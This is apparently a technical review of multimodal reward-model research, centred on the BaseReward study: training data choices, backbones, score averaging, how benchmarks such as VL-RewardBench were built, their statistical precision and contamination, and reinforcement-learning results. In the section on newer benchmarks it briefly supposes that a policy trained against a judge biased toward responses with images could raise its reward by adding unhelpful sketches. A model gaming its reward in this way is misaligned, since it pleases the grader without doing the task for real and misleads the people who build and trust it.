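BaseReward uses 2.8 million pairs, far more than most of its rivals, and about 70% of them come from MMPR. One of the study's own comparisons suggests that fewer might be enough. Ultra-All and Ultra-Hard come from the same source, but Ultra-Hard keeps only the pairs with the largest difference in rated quality, which should make them easier to judge, despite the name. The model trained on Ultra-Hard, with about a fifth of the pairs, scored within three points of the one trained on Ultra-All on each multimodal test and slightly better on text. Zhang and colleagues kept Ultra-Hard for the final mixture, but they report no similar test for MMPR.

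*Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also selects clear-cut pairs, but uses the reward model's own uncertainty, measured as entropy, to find them. The model is generative and ends its judgement with a single token naming the better response. If it gives one response a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy of that choice is 0.06. At 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. On 80,000 preference pairs, the model's accuracy fell as the entropy rose. High entropy can mean that a pair is hard or that its label is doubtful, and the method drops the pair in both cases.

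The researchers began with 17,000 difficult pairs, of the sort that GPT-4o often gets wrong on its first attempt, and kept the 2,500 with the lowest entropy. They compared several ways of choosing the data for reinforcement learning:

| Data for reinforcement learning | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3 |
| All 17,000 pairs | 71.4 |
| 2,500 random pairs | 69.8 |
| 2,500 pairs with the highest entropy | 69.0 |
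| 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy | 71.1 |
| The same low-entropy pairs, sorted from low to high entropy | 77.2 |

The 2,500 pairs were used only in the last stage of training, after the model had learned to imitate 100,000 written judgements, and the model went through those pairs 20 times. The figure is therefore not comparable with BaseReward's 2.8 million. The study does show that about 85% of the pairs in that stage were dispensable.

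The gain from sorting is harder to believe. Choosing low-entropy pairs gained 1.4 points over random ones, and sorting them gained another 6. Compared with training on all 17,000 pairs, the sorted run improved reasoning from 68.8% to 88.3% but left hallucination unchanged at 76.5%. Li and colleagues also tried easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders, and neither changed their result by more than 1.4 points. However, they trained only a linear head on a frozen backbone, where order should matter less. A builder can copy the sorting with almost no extra work, but someone should repeat the experiment before others rely on a 6-point gain.

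Another option is to repair weak pairs. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a scalar model with the same backbone as BaseReward, trained on only about 190,000 pairs, some 70% of which include images. The team merged three public datasets (LLaVA-Critic, RLAIF-V and the text-only Skywork-Reward-Preference), then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and pairs with ambiguous labels, which left about 200,000. They trained a temporary reward model on these pairs and used it to score the whole collection. Where the preferred response scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred response. This step left 150,000 pairs, to which the team added about 50,000 human-labelled comparisons of maths and science reasoning.

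The finished model scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, the best result in the paper's comparison but 9 points below BaseReward. Wang and colleagues did not test their cleaning steps separately, and two of the steps look risky. Scores aren't comparable across prompts under the Bradley-Terry loss, so the rule for low-scoring responses may pick out certain prompts rather than bad answers, though the rule for small differences doesn't have this problem. And if GPT-4o writes many of the preferred responses, the reward model can learn to recognise GPT-4o's style.

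Li and colleagues encountered an extreme version of this style problem when they trained a head to prefer human captions over the policy's captions for the same images. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked the captions with more hallucinations. To solve this, they made the two responses in each pair almost identical. A program takes a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" and changes "red" to "blue". The caption's author, length and style stay the same, so the main thing left to learn is the fact about the image. One processor core produced 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds, without human or model labeling.

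With 15,000 pairs each, the edited captions beat RLAIF-V's curated pairs by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench (excluding safety) and by 2 to 5 on VL-RewardBench. Quadrupling the number of edited captions changed the result by at most 1.4 points. This applies to a frozen backbone with a few thousand trainable parameters, which may be too few to hold more information. Training the whole backbone on the same RLAIF-V pairs raised overall accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%.

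More data can make a large difference when the backbone is trainable. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained their jointly scoring model, built on Molmo2-4B, with 73,000 preference samples and again with 436,000. Its score rose from 62.1 to 82.2 on VL-RewardBench but fell from 73.8 to 73.2 on Multimodal RewardBench. The larger set also has a different mix of sources, so size may not be the cause. The version trained on the larger set slightly exceeds BaseReward's 80.9 on VL-RewardBench, with about a sixth of the data and a smaller backbone. Both VL-RewardBench scores are averages across categories.

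A few hundred thousand well-chosen pairs therefore seem enough to train a competitive scalar model. Adding pairs that cover a missing skill will probably help more than adding more of the same.

### The backbone

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on eight backbones from two families, Alibaba's Qwen-VL and the InternVL series from Shanghai AI Laboratory:

| Backbone | Parameters | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Text tests |
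|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 8 billion | 69.8 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| InternVL3 | 1 billion | 67.0 | 77.8 | 52.7 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 73.8 | 83.0 | 66.4 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 74.8 | 83.7 | 67.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 78.0 | 90.0 | 68.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 71.1 | 91.8 | 66.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 79.8 | 93.5 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
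| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 82.8 | 92.9 | 70.5 | 69.1 |

The researchers conclude that Qwen-VL is stronger on multimodal tests and InternVL on text. At seven to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL led InternVL3 by 5 points on VL-RewardBench and almost 10 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but the two were level on Multimodal RewardBench. InternVL3 led by almost 14 points on text. After training on the final mixture, which includes half a million text-only pairs, InternVL3 still led on text, by 81.1 to 74.8, and Qwen2.5-VL led on the multimodal tests, by 81.0 to 78.1.

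Newer versions of the same backbone improved accuracy only slightly. The mean of the three multimodal accuracies rose by about 2 points from InternVL2 to InternVL3 and by about 1 point from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL.

Later studies suggest that the best backbone depends on the reward model's design. In Yang, Ma and colleagues' experiments with 73,000 samples, Qwen3-VL-4B beat Molmo2-4B by 9 points when the model scored each response separately. When it scored the responses together, the gap was 0.3 points. Li and colleagues got 68.2% on VL-RewardBench with Qwen3-VL-8B, but 60.2% when they moved their linear head to GLM-4.1V-9B without adjusting anything. Builders considering a new backbone should run a small comparison with the head and data they plan to use, because a ranking from someone else's setup may not hold in theirs.

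### How much does size add?

The mean of Qwen2.5-VL's three multimodal accuracies rises from 80.1 at 7 billion parameters to 82.1 at 32 billion. (The paper's own averages, 80.2 and 81.1, count MM-RLHF-RewardBench twice, the second time with a stricter measure.) Apparently identical runs elsewhere in the study differ by at least as much. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend models below 10 billion parameters to anyone with limited computing power. Very small models lose too much accuracy, though, since InternVL3 scores almost 9 points lower with 1 billion parameters than with 2 billion.

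Increasing model size helps more on text. Qwen2.5-VL gains 6.1 points on the text tests between 7 and 32 billion parameters. InternVL3 gains just as much between 2 and 8 billion, while its multimodal mean rises by only one point. The conclusion that size matters little therefore applies to judging answers to questions about images, but not to the text tests.

Zhang and colleagues did not test backbones of 72 billion parameters or more, and they leave open whether these would do much better. Li and colleagues provide newer evidence for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their linear heads on Qwen3-VL scored 66.9% on VL-RewardBench at 2 billion parameters, 68.0% at 4 billion, 68.2% at 8 billion and 72.4% at 32 billion, so the largest gain came between 8 and 32 billion. These heads read a layer well below the top of the network (twelve layers below it in the two largest models), and heads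 that read the last layer did worse at every size. Reward models that use only the final layer, as BaseReward does, might therefore miss some of the benefit of a larger backbone.

Size also seems to matter more for models that reason in writing. In *MSRL*, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the scalar model's score on VL-RewardBench by 3.1 points, and raised the score of the generative model with the full training by 6.2.

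The evidence on larger reward models is indirect. Yang, Ma and colleagues tested general-purpose models as judges without any reward training. InternVL3 averaged 57.8% over six benchmarks at 8 billion parameters and 65.1% at 78 billion. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) used text models from the Qwen2.5 family as the reward in reinforcement learning and measured the resulting policies. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, the policy scored 80.1% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, 85.9% with 14 billion, 88.0% with 32 billion and 90.1% with 72 billion. The policy improved with each larger reward model, though the gains were smaller beyond 14 billion. Measuring the policy is an advantage of this study, but its reward models were text models judging written answers, so the result may not apply to scalar models that look at the image.

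In image generation, a reward model for spatial relations improved only from 95.8% to 97.3% when scaled from 7 to 32 billion parameters, according to *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026). Its developers chose the smaller version to save compute during reinforcement learning. The smaller size is a sensible default for any scalar model in a training loop, but 32 billion parameters are easier to justify for filtering a dataset once.

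### A separate model for text?

Many policies answer both questions about images and text-only questions. For these, Zhang and colleagues advise training a separate text reward model and sending each prompt to the model that fits it, as the developers of MiMo-VL do. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on seven datasets with a version trained only on the four text-only sets among them. Adding the multimodal pairs did not improve results on the text benchmarks, and two text-only language models of similar size, trained on the same four sets, beat both versions.

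*Skywork-VL Reward* is at least a partial counterexample. It scored 90.1% on the text benchmark RewardBench, where Zhang and colleagues reached 80.9% with the same backbone and about ten times as many text-only pairs. Wang and colleagues trained it first on multimodal pairs alone, then added the text-only pairs at a tenth of the learning rate. They also used a text dataset that people had already filtered carefully. Either choice might explain the difference, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The best text-only reward models in its comparison still led with 93.1%, 3 points above *Skywork-VL Reward* and 12 above Zhang and colleagues' model.

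Sending each prompt to one of two models requires memory for both but no extra scoring runs, so the advice is reasonable for a team that can host both. A team that can't should try the two-stage training before accepting weak performance on text.

### Averaging several reward models

Since Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have different strengths, Zhang and colleagues also combined their scores. They tried a plain average and two sets of weights fitted on 1,000 pairs from the training datasets. One set favored the more accurate model. The other favored the model with the larger average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses, which they took as a sign of confidence.

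| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench (text) | RM-Bench (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 79.9 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3-8B alone | 79.9 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 81.4 | 91.2 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 72.9 |
| Weighted by confidence | 81.4 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 73.0 |
| Plain average | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 85.8 | 75.7 |
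| Plain average with a Qwen3-8B text model | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 88.3 | 77.1 |

The plain average of the two models reaches a multimodal mean of 82.6, against 81.0 for Qwen2.5-VL alone. The weighted versions reach 81.2 and 80.4, so fitting weights did not improve on the plain average. On three of the five benchmarks, the plain average is slightly worse than the better of the two models, although the paper describes the gains as substantial. The plain average is useful mainly because it comes close to the better model on every benchmark, without anyone having to know in advance which model that is.

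When scores are averaged, a model whose scores cover a wider range will determine the result in most disagreements, whether or not it is more accurate. Suppose one model scores the plain kitchen response 1 point above the newspaper response, and another scores it 4 points below. The average favours the newspaper response by 1.5 points, even if the second model's gap is larger only because its scores are more spread out. Weighting by confidence gives such a model even more influence, which may be why that method did worst on the multimodal tests.

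The accuracy-weighted version scored about 3 points lower than a plain average on both text benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The drop is puzzling because the two methods should be nearly the same. Accuracies of 90% and 85%, for example, would give weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

For the final version, Zhang and colleagues paired BaseReward with a second model trained the same way on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. The pair scored 84.4% on VL-RewardBench, 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 73.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. These scores are between 0.8 and 2.3 points higher than BaseReward's alone, but using two models doubles the compute needed for scoring.

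### The final BaseReward configuration

- **Type:** scalar reward model
- **Backbone:** Qwen2.5-VL-7B
- **Reward head:** two layers with SiLU between them
- **Loss:** Bradley-Terry, with no extra terms and no length normalisation
- **Multimodal data:** MMPR (2 million pairs), R1-Reward (200,000) and RLAIF-V (83,000)
- **Text-only data:** Olmo-2 (378,000 pairs), Tulu-3 (65,000), Ultra-Hard (63,000) and the mixed small sets (63,000)
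- **Learning rate:** 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best of four values between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵
- **Batch size:** 128
- **Hardware:** 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs
- **Optional second model for averaging:** the same data and training on Qwen2-VL-7B

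## What do the static benchmarks measure?

Most of the advice so far rests on scores from three static benchmarks: VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. They differ greatly in how their response pairs were chosen, so the same percentage can mean different things on each. A newer benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, gives some idea of how quickly such tests and the models used as judges go out of date.

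### How researchers built the four benchmarks

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) consists largely of pairs that small models get wrong. It draws these pairs from five existing preference datasets. VLFeedback and WildVision cover general questions, while RLAIF-V, RLHF-V and POVID cover hallucination. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the responses in random order. The researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged and checked them by hand. They removed pairs that were mislabeled, ambiguous or different only in style, which left 932.

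Another 318 pairs test reasoning. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two existing test sets, and the researchers paired responses whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o proposed the labels and people checked them.

The filter makes VL-RewardBench scores lower than a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scored 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini models judged more than 95% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, but the best of them scored 67.2% on the benchmark. Hallucination accounts for 749 of the 1,250 pairs, and the most common error is an object that isn't in the image, like the newspaper on the kitchen table. A high score therefore mainly means that a model catches invented objects that small models miss.

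*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers more subjects and does not select pairs for how well they fool a judge. Its 5,211 pairs use prompts from eleven existing datasets. For general questions, two models from a pool of six answered each prompt, and three annotators compared the answers. For knowledge and maths, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Since both came from the same model, their style gives little indication of which is correct. Experts then checked the reasoning in the correct responses and discarded the 40% in which it was flawed.

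The coding pairs are a less convincing test. In 300 of the 582 pairs, the preferred response is the original LaTeX source of an equation, table or algorithm, and the rejected one is a model's attempt to reproduce it. A reward model could get these right by recognising the original author's style, or get them wrong by preferring a model's style. BaseReward's 50.3% on coding may therefore reflect how it responds to style as much as its ability to judge code.

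MM-RLHF-RewardBench is far smaller, with 170 pairs. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators score and rank responses to about 30,000 prompts covering images, video and safety, which gave 120,000 preference pairs for training. For the benchmark, they drew ten examples at random from each category, each with several ranked responses. They report pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure, Acc+, which counts an example as correct only if the reward model orders all of its pairs correctly.

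*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, collects 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing answers that mix text with images, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning task resembles what BaseReward does. The responses come from 23 models and agents, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the three generation tasks, nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and a further check for disagreement and near-ties removed about half of them.

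The reasoning pairs needed a different procedure because those prompts have known answers. Annotators judged each response separately. A preferred response had to have the right answer and reasoning in which none of the three annotators found a major error. The rejected response had either a wrong answer or a right answer with faulty reasoning.

### Scores and their precision

Zhang and colleagues report these overall accuracies for the finished BaseReward. The standard errors are for the single model.

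| Benchmark | Pairs | BaseReward | With the second model | Best rival in the study | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 71.9 (R1-Reward) | 1.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 82.2 (R1-Reward) | 0.6 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 82.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 2.1 |

(Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 pairs here instead of 5,211 because the licence of one source dataset keeps 500 of them out of the public release.)

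The standard error shows how far a score would typically move if the builders drew a fresh set of pairs from the same sources. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs, it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

BaseReward scores 91.8% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. With a sample of 170, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of about 88% to 96%.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 170 pairs aren't independent. The Acc+ scores fit a test of 46 examples, since BaseReward's 80.43% is 37 out of 46, and other models' scores of 78.26% and 65.22% are 36 and 30 out of 46. Several pairs therefore share a prompt, and a reward model that misreads one photo may get all of them wrong. If a model always got the pairs in each example either all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 4.1 points. The standard error for Acc+ itself is 5.8 points.

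BaseReward scored 91.76% (156 of 170 pairs), and the version built on Qwen2-VL-7B scored 90.59% (154 pairs). Even if the two models disagreed on only two pairs, the same model would win both by chance half the time. If they disagreed on more, a net difference of two would be even weaker evidence. This benchmark therefore gives no reason to prefer one backbone to the other. The seven reward heads that Zhang and colleagues compared range from 87.1% to 92.9% on the same benchmark, a spread of ten pairs.

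BaseReward's lead over earlier models is more solid. The paper reports a relative lead of 11.9%. BaseReward beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9.4 points, or 16 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. There is little room for higher scores, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own reward model reached only about 90% even when it scored from the human annotators' written critiques.

In the backbone comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads InternVL3-8B by almost ten points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but Zhang and colleagues may have tested the two model families on different sets. The Qwen scores all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 170. None of the four InternVL scores does, though they would fit a test of 153 pairs in 37 examples. If the test sets did differ, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the backbone.

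Among the finished reward models discussed so far, the BaseReward ensemble's 84.4% and 92.9% and R1-Reward's 82.2% are the highest overall accuracies on these benchmarks. (The Qwen2.5-VL-7B model from the backbone comparison reached 93.5% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, getting one more pair right than the ensemble.) On VL-RewardBench's category average, the jointly scoring model from *You Only Judge Once* reached 82.2% and the BaseReward ensemble 82.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge in the January 2026 paper, averaging 76.3%.

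### Averages that don't match

The public version of Multimodal RewardBench has seven category scores. An overall score can weight every category equally or every pair equally, and Zhang and colleagues' results table mixes the two methods. BaseReward's 72.8% is an average over pairs, while the table's figures for GPT-4o (70.8%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71.9%) are averages over categories.

Averaged over pairs, the single BaseReward model and GPT-4o both score 72.8%, slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.6%), though all five are within a point of one another. Li and colleagues independently obtained the same figure for GPT-4o. R1-Reward is far ahead, at 82.2% on either average. The BaseReward paper calls its result the second best on this benchmark, but that ranking does not hold for the single model when all the models are averaged the same way.

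The paper gives three overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench for what seems to be the same scalar model, trained on the R1-Reward data: 64.5% in the comparison of model types, 61.7% in the summary of datasets and 67.9% in the detailed breakdown. The same mixture of averages explains most of the gap between 64.5% and 67.9%. The 64.5% is an average over categories, and averaging over pairs gives 67.3%. The 61.7% matches neither average and is probably an error. If this is right, R1-Reward leads the scalar model by about 15 points instead of 18, and the R1-Reward data are a better training set than the summary suggests.

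The category labels for VL-RewardBench must be wrong in one of the paper's tables. In the comparison of model types, R1-Reward scores 63.8% on reasoning and 64.8% on general questions, but in the table of final results these scores are swapped. The comparison of datasets seems to use the same column order as the comparison of model types, so the paper's conclusion about "reasoning" on this benchmark may apply to general questions instead.

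The final category scores also don't match the overall scores. Weighted by the category sizes that Li, Wei and colleagues published, BaseReward's three scores average 86.1%, but Zhang and colleagues report 82.2% overall. R1-Reward's average 77.2%, against a reported 71.9%. The reported figures would roughly fit if hallucination made up about 35% of the pairs, but it makes up 60% in the benchmark's own split. Until someone explains the mismatch, overall accuracy is the safest number to compare across papers.

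### Training pairs and test pairs from the same sources

BaseReward was trained on four of the datasets that supplied the test pairs. VL-RewardBench draws on RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a sample of MM-RLHF. BaseReward's training mixture includes RLAIF-V directly and the other three through the R1-Reward data. The main text of *BaseReward* does not describe a check for examples shared between the training and test data.

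Li and colleagues searched VL-RewardBench for overlap with RLAIF-V by looking for nearly identical images and identical prompts. They found overlap in 326 of the 1,247 pairs in their copy. Models they had fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on these pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. This advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs. For example, a two-billion-parameter model trained on RLAIF-V scored 73.5% on the whole benchmark, against 70.9% for a small head trained on edited captions. On the pairs without overlap, the model scored 72.7% and the head 74.7%.

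A gain of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the pairs would add 4 to 5 points to the overall score. If BaseReward benefited as much, the overlap could account for up to half of its 10-point lead over R1-Reward. The true effect could be smaller, because RLAIF-V makes up only 3% of BaseReward's training pairs and R1-Reward has overlaps too. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by scoring BaseReward on the 921 clean pairs.

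Zhang, Yu and colleagues do not mention, in describing how they sampled the test pairs for MM-RLHF-RewardBench, whether they removed those pairs from the training data. Even if they did, the remaining pairs have the same mix of prompts, the same responding models and the same annotators, so a reward model trained on them is tested on data similar to its training data.

Yet training on MM-RLHF pairs doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high scores on this benchmark. Scalar models trained only on text scored between 79% and 85%, apart from the one trained on the weak SHP dataset. R1-Reward, which was trained on MM-RLHF pairs, scored 80.6%. The pairs may have added the last few points to BaseReward's score.

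Multimodal RewardBench seems less contaminated, since Li and colleagues found only 18 pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V. BaseReward also does worst relative to its rivals on this benchmark, as one would expect if shared sources had raised its scores on the other two.

### Choosing a recipe on its own test

Zhang and colleagues chose the reward head, datasets and backbone by comparing scores on these benchmarks, then reported the finished model's scores on the same benchmarks. Choosing the highest score favors options that were lucky as well as options that are better. If seven reward heads were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would on average be about 1.35 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 1.6 points on VL-RewardBench and 3 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The heads were all tested on the same pairs, so they share some of the luck and the gap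 could be smaller, but variation between training runs, which this estimate leaves out, could make it larger.

This bias is too small to explain BaseReward's 10-point lead on VL-RewardBench. It matters more for the individual recommendations, many of which rest on differences of one to three points.

Li and colleagues handled the problem better. They used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which backbone layer to feed into their reward head, then treated that benchmark as development data. Their evidence that the method transfers comes from VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2, which they had not used to make any choices. A builder who follows the BaseReward recipe can do the same by setting aside one benchmark until the design is final.

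### A safety score that one habit can decide

The safety column of Multimodal RewardBench originally had 508 pairs about social bias and 500 about hateful memes. The public version leaves out the memes because of the licence, so it tests safety with the bias pairs alone. A typical prompt shows a photo of a person and the question "Is this person rich or poor?" The preferred answer is always "unclear", and the rejected answer is a definite one, such as "rich". A reward model can therefore get nearly all 508 pairs right by habitually favouring "unclear", or nearly all wrong by habitually favouring definite answers.

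For Li and colleagues' two reward heads, which scored at opposite extremes on this column, that habit was scoring responses by their length. The researchers repeated a simpler version of the training eight times with different random seeds. The two-billion-parameter model averaged 96.7% and the eight-billion-parameter model 56.9%, with a spread of about one point, so the difference isn't noise. The smaller model's scores fell as responses got longer (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's rose (+0.44).

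The same thing could plausibly explain why the safety score in *BaseReward* ranges from 38.2% to 97.7% depending on the training data. Two apparently identical runs on the R1-Reward data scored 38.2% and 42.9%, a small gap compared with the full range, which suggests that the training data, not chance, cause most of the variation. But a dataset could also teach a model to prefer definite answers to cautious ones, or to recognise stereotypes. *BaseReward* does not report how its models' scores vary with length, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

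Whatever the cause, the column distorts the comparison of datasets. The table below gives the average over pairs with and without it, worked out from the published category scores:

| Training data | Safety | All categories | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 38.2 | 67.9 | 71.5 |
| Mixed small sets (text only) | 82.5 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| Olmo-2 (text only) | 85.4 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Ultra-Hard (text only) | 60.2 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
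| Tulu-3 (text only) | 94.7 | 70.1 | 67.1 |
| MMPR | 97.7 | 68.4 | 64.8 |

(The paper lists 69.8 for MMPR, which doesn't match its category scores.)

The R1-Reward data rank last when the safety column is included and first when it is excluded. Zhang and colleagues' claim that text-only data have a clear advantage on this benchmark thus depends on the 508 safety pairs, which all have the same correct answer. Most of what BaseReward gained here from 14 times as much data also depends on those pairs. BaseReward scores about 5 points higher overall than the scalar model trained on the R1-Reward data alone, but without the safety column it scores 71.8% and the scalar model 71.5%.

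Li and colleagues leave out safety and the short visual questions when they compare their models. On the remaining five categories, their eight-billion-parameter model beats the two-billion-parameter one by 65.8% to 60.2%, although it loses by 65.9% to 70.8% overall. Other users of the benchmark should at least report the safety score separately. VL-RewardBench is less prone to this problem because its preferred and rejected responses are the same length on average.

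### Newer responses and older judges

GPT-4o helped build many of the datasets and benchmarks in this field, by writing preferred responses or proposing labels. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, its scores ranged from 51.9% on reasoning to 65.0% on its best task. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier models. GPT-5 averaged 72.2%. On the three generation tasks, human annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time.

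The filter removed pairs on which nearly all nine judges agreed, so these scores somewhat understate everyday performance. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were among the nine and Gemini 3 Pro was not, which might give Gemini a small advantage. This can't be the main reason for Gemini's lead, because the gap is largest on the reasoning task (79.5% to GPT-5's 70.2%), which did not use this filter.

Older trained reward models did poorly too. In judging generated images, ImageReward (2023) scored 54.0% and UnifiedReward (2025) scored 59.8%, while Qwen3-VL-32B, an open general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge, scored 64.1%. On reasoning with text-only answers, UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9% and GPT-5 83.8%. EditReward was the exception, scoring 67.2% on image editing, slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-32B.

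Hu and colleagues suggest that many of these reward models learned from the outputs of earlier, weaker generators and don't transfer to newer ones. Preference training still improved scores over the same backbone without it, adding 9.4 points for EditReward and the same for UnifiedReward on generated images, but only 1.4 points for UnifiedReward on reasoning. A builder who trained a reward model a year ago should therefore retest it on responses from current models before reusing it, and compare it with a recent general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge.

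The benchmark also shows a bias toward responses with images, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Some responses in the reasoning task include images, such as a sketch drawn while solving the problem. When only one response had images, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if the better response had images, but only 38.9% if the better response was text alone. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A policy trained against a judge with this bias could raise its reward by adding sketches, whether or not they helped.

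Hu and colleagues also compared judges' accuracy on pairs in which both responses came from one model with their accuracy on pairs from two different models. On the three generation tasks, the best judges were mostly 5 to 13 points less accurate on same-model pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on same-model pairs of generated images and 79.7% on different-model pairs. There was no consistent gap on reasoning. In Best-of-N and GRPO, every response comes from the same policy, so for generation tasks, same-model accuracy is the better guide to how a judge will perform there.

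## What happened when these reward models were used for training?

Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward by using it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. They used the GRPO algorithm with eight responses per prompt and trained for one epoch (a single pass through the prompts) with a batch size of 256.

The prompts came from V\*, which tests the perception of small details, arXivQA, which has questions about charts, and ThinkLite-VL, which covers reasoning. All of them have known answers, so the researchers could compare reward models with a simple check of the answer. They trained the same starting policy with four different rewards:

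- Exact match: 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.
- BaseReward: the reward model's score.
- Hybrid: 1 if the response matches the known answer, and otherwise BaseReward's score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by a sigmoid.
- R1-Reward: the sum of a response's preference scores against the other seven responses.

The trained policies then took a set of standard tests. Higher is better in every row:

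| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | Exact match | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench (general) | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MMStar (general) | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V\* (small details) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
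| LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (conversation) | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista (maths) | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

The hybrid reward improved every score, by 2.7 points on average. BaseReward alone gained 1.6 points, R1-Reward 0.8 and exact match 0.1.

Exact match has a low average because its gains and losses nearly cancel out. It improved the hallucination and maths scores but lowered each conversation score by two points, probably because it gives no credit for a helpful explanation. BaseReward had the opposite effect, adding 5.6 points on WildVision and losing 0.9 on MathVista. Although it had correctly ranked 82.7% of the maths pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, a static benchmark, training with it did not make the policy better at maths.

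BaseReward trained a better policy overall than R1-Reward and was ahead in seven of the nine rows of results. The paper claims that BaseReward won on all the benchmarks, but R1-Reward was ahead on MMBench and MathVista, though only by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

The static benchmarks gave conflicting predictions of which reward model would train the better policy. R1-Reward leads by 82.2 to 72.8 on Multimodal RewardBench, while BaseReward leads by 10 to 11 points on the other two benchmarks. A builder who relied on Multimodal RewardBench would have picked R1-Reward, which in most cases trained the weaker policy. But two reward models are too few to show which benchmark is the better guide in general.

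### How far to trust the result

Several of the tests are small. V\* has 191 questions, so BaseReward's one-point gain there amounts to two questions. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions. If only one of two policies were right on 15% of them, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.2 points. The hybrid's lead of 1.2 points over exact match on MathVista could easily be luck, and its gain of 2.5 points over the starting policy is only about two standard errors.

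The hybrid's improvement in all nine rows is stronger evidence than an improvement in any single row. But all nine scores come from one trained policy, and the paper reports no repeated runs. If a second run with the same reward scored a point worse in every row by chance, the gap between BaseReward and R1-Reward would disappear.

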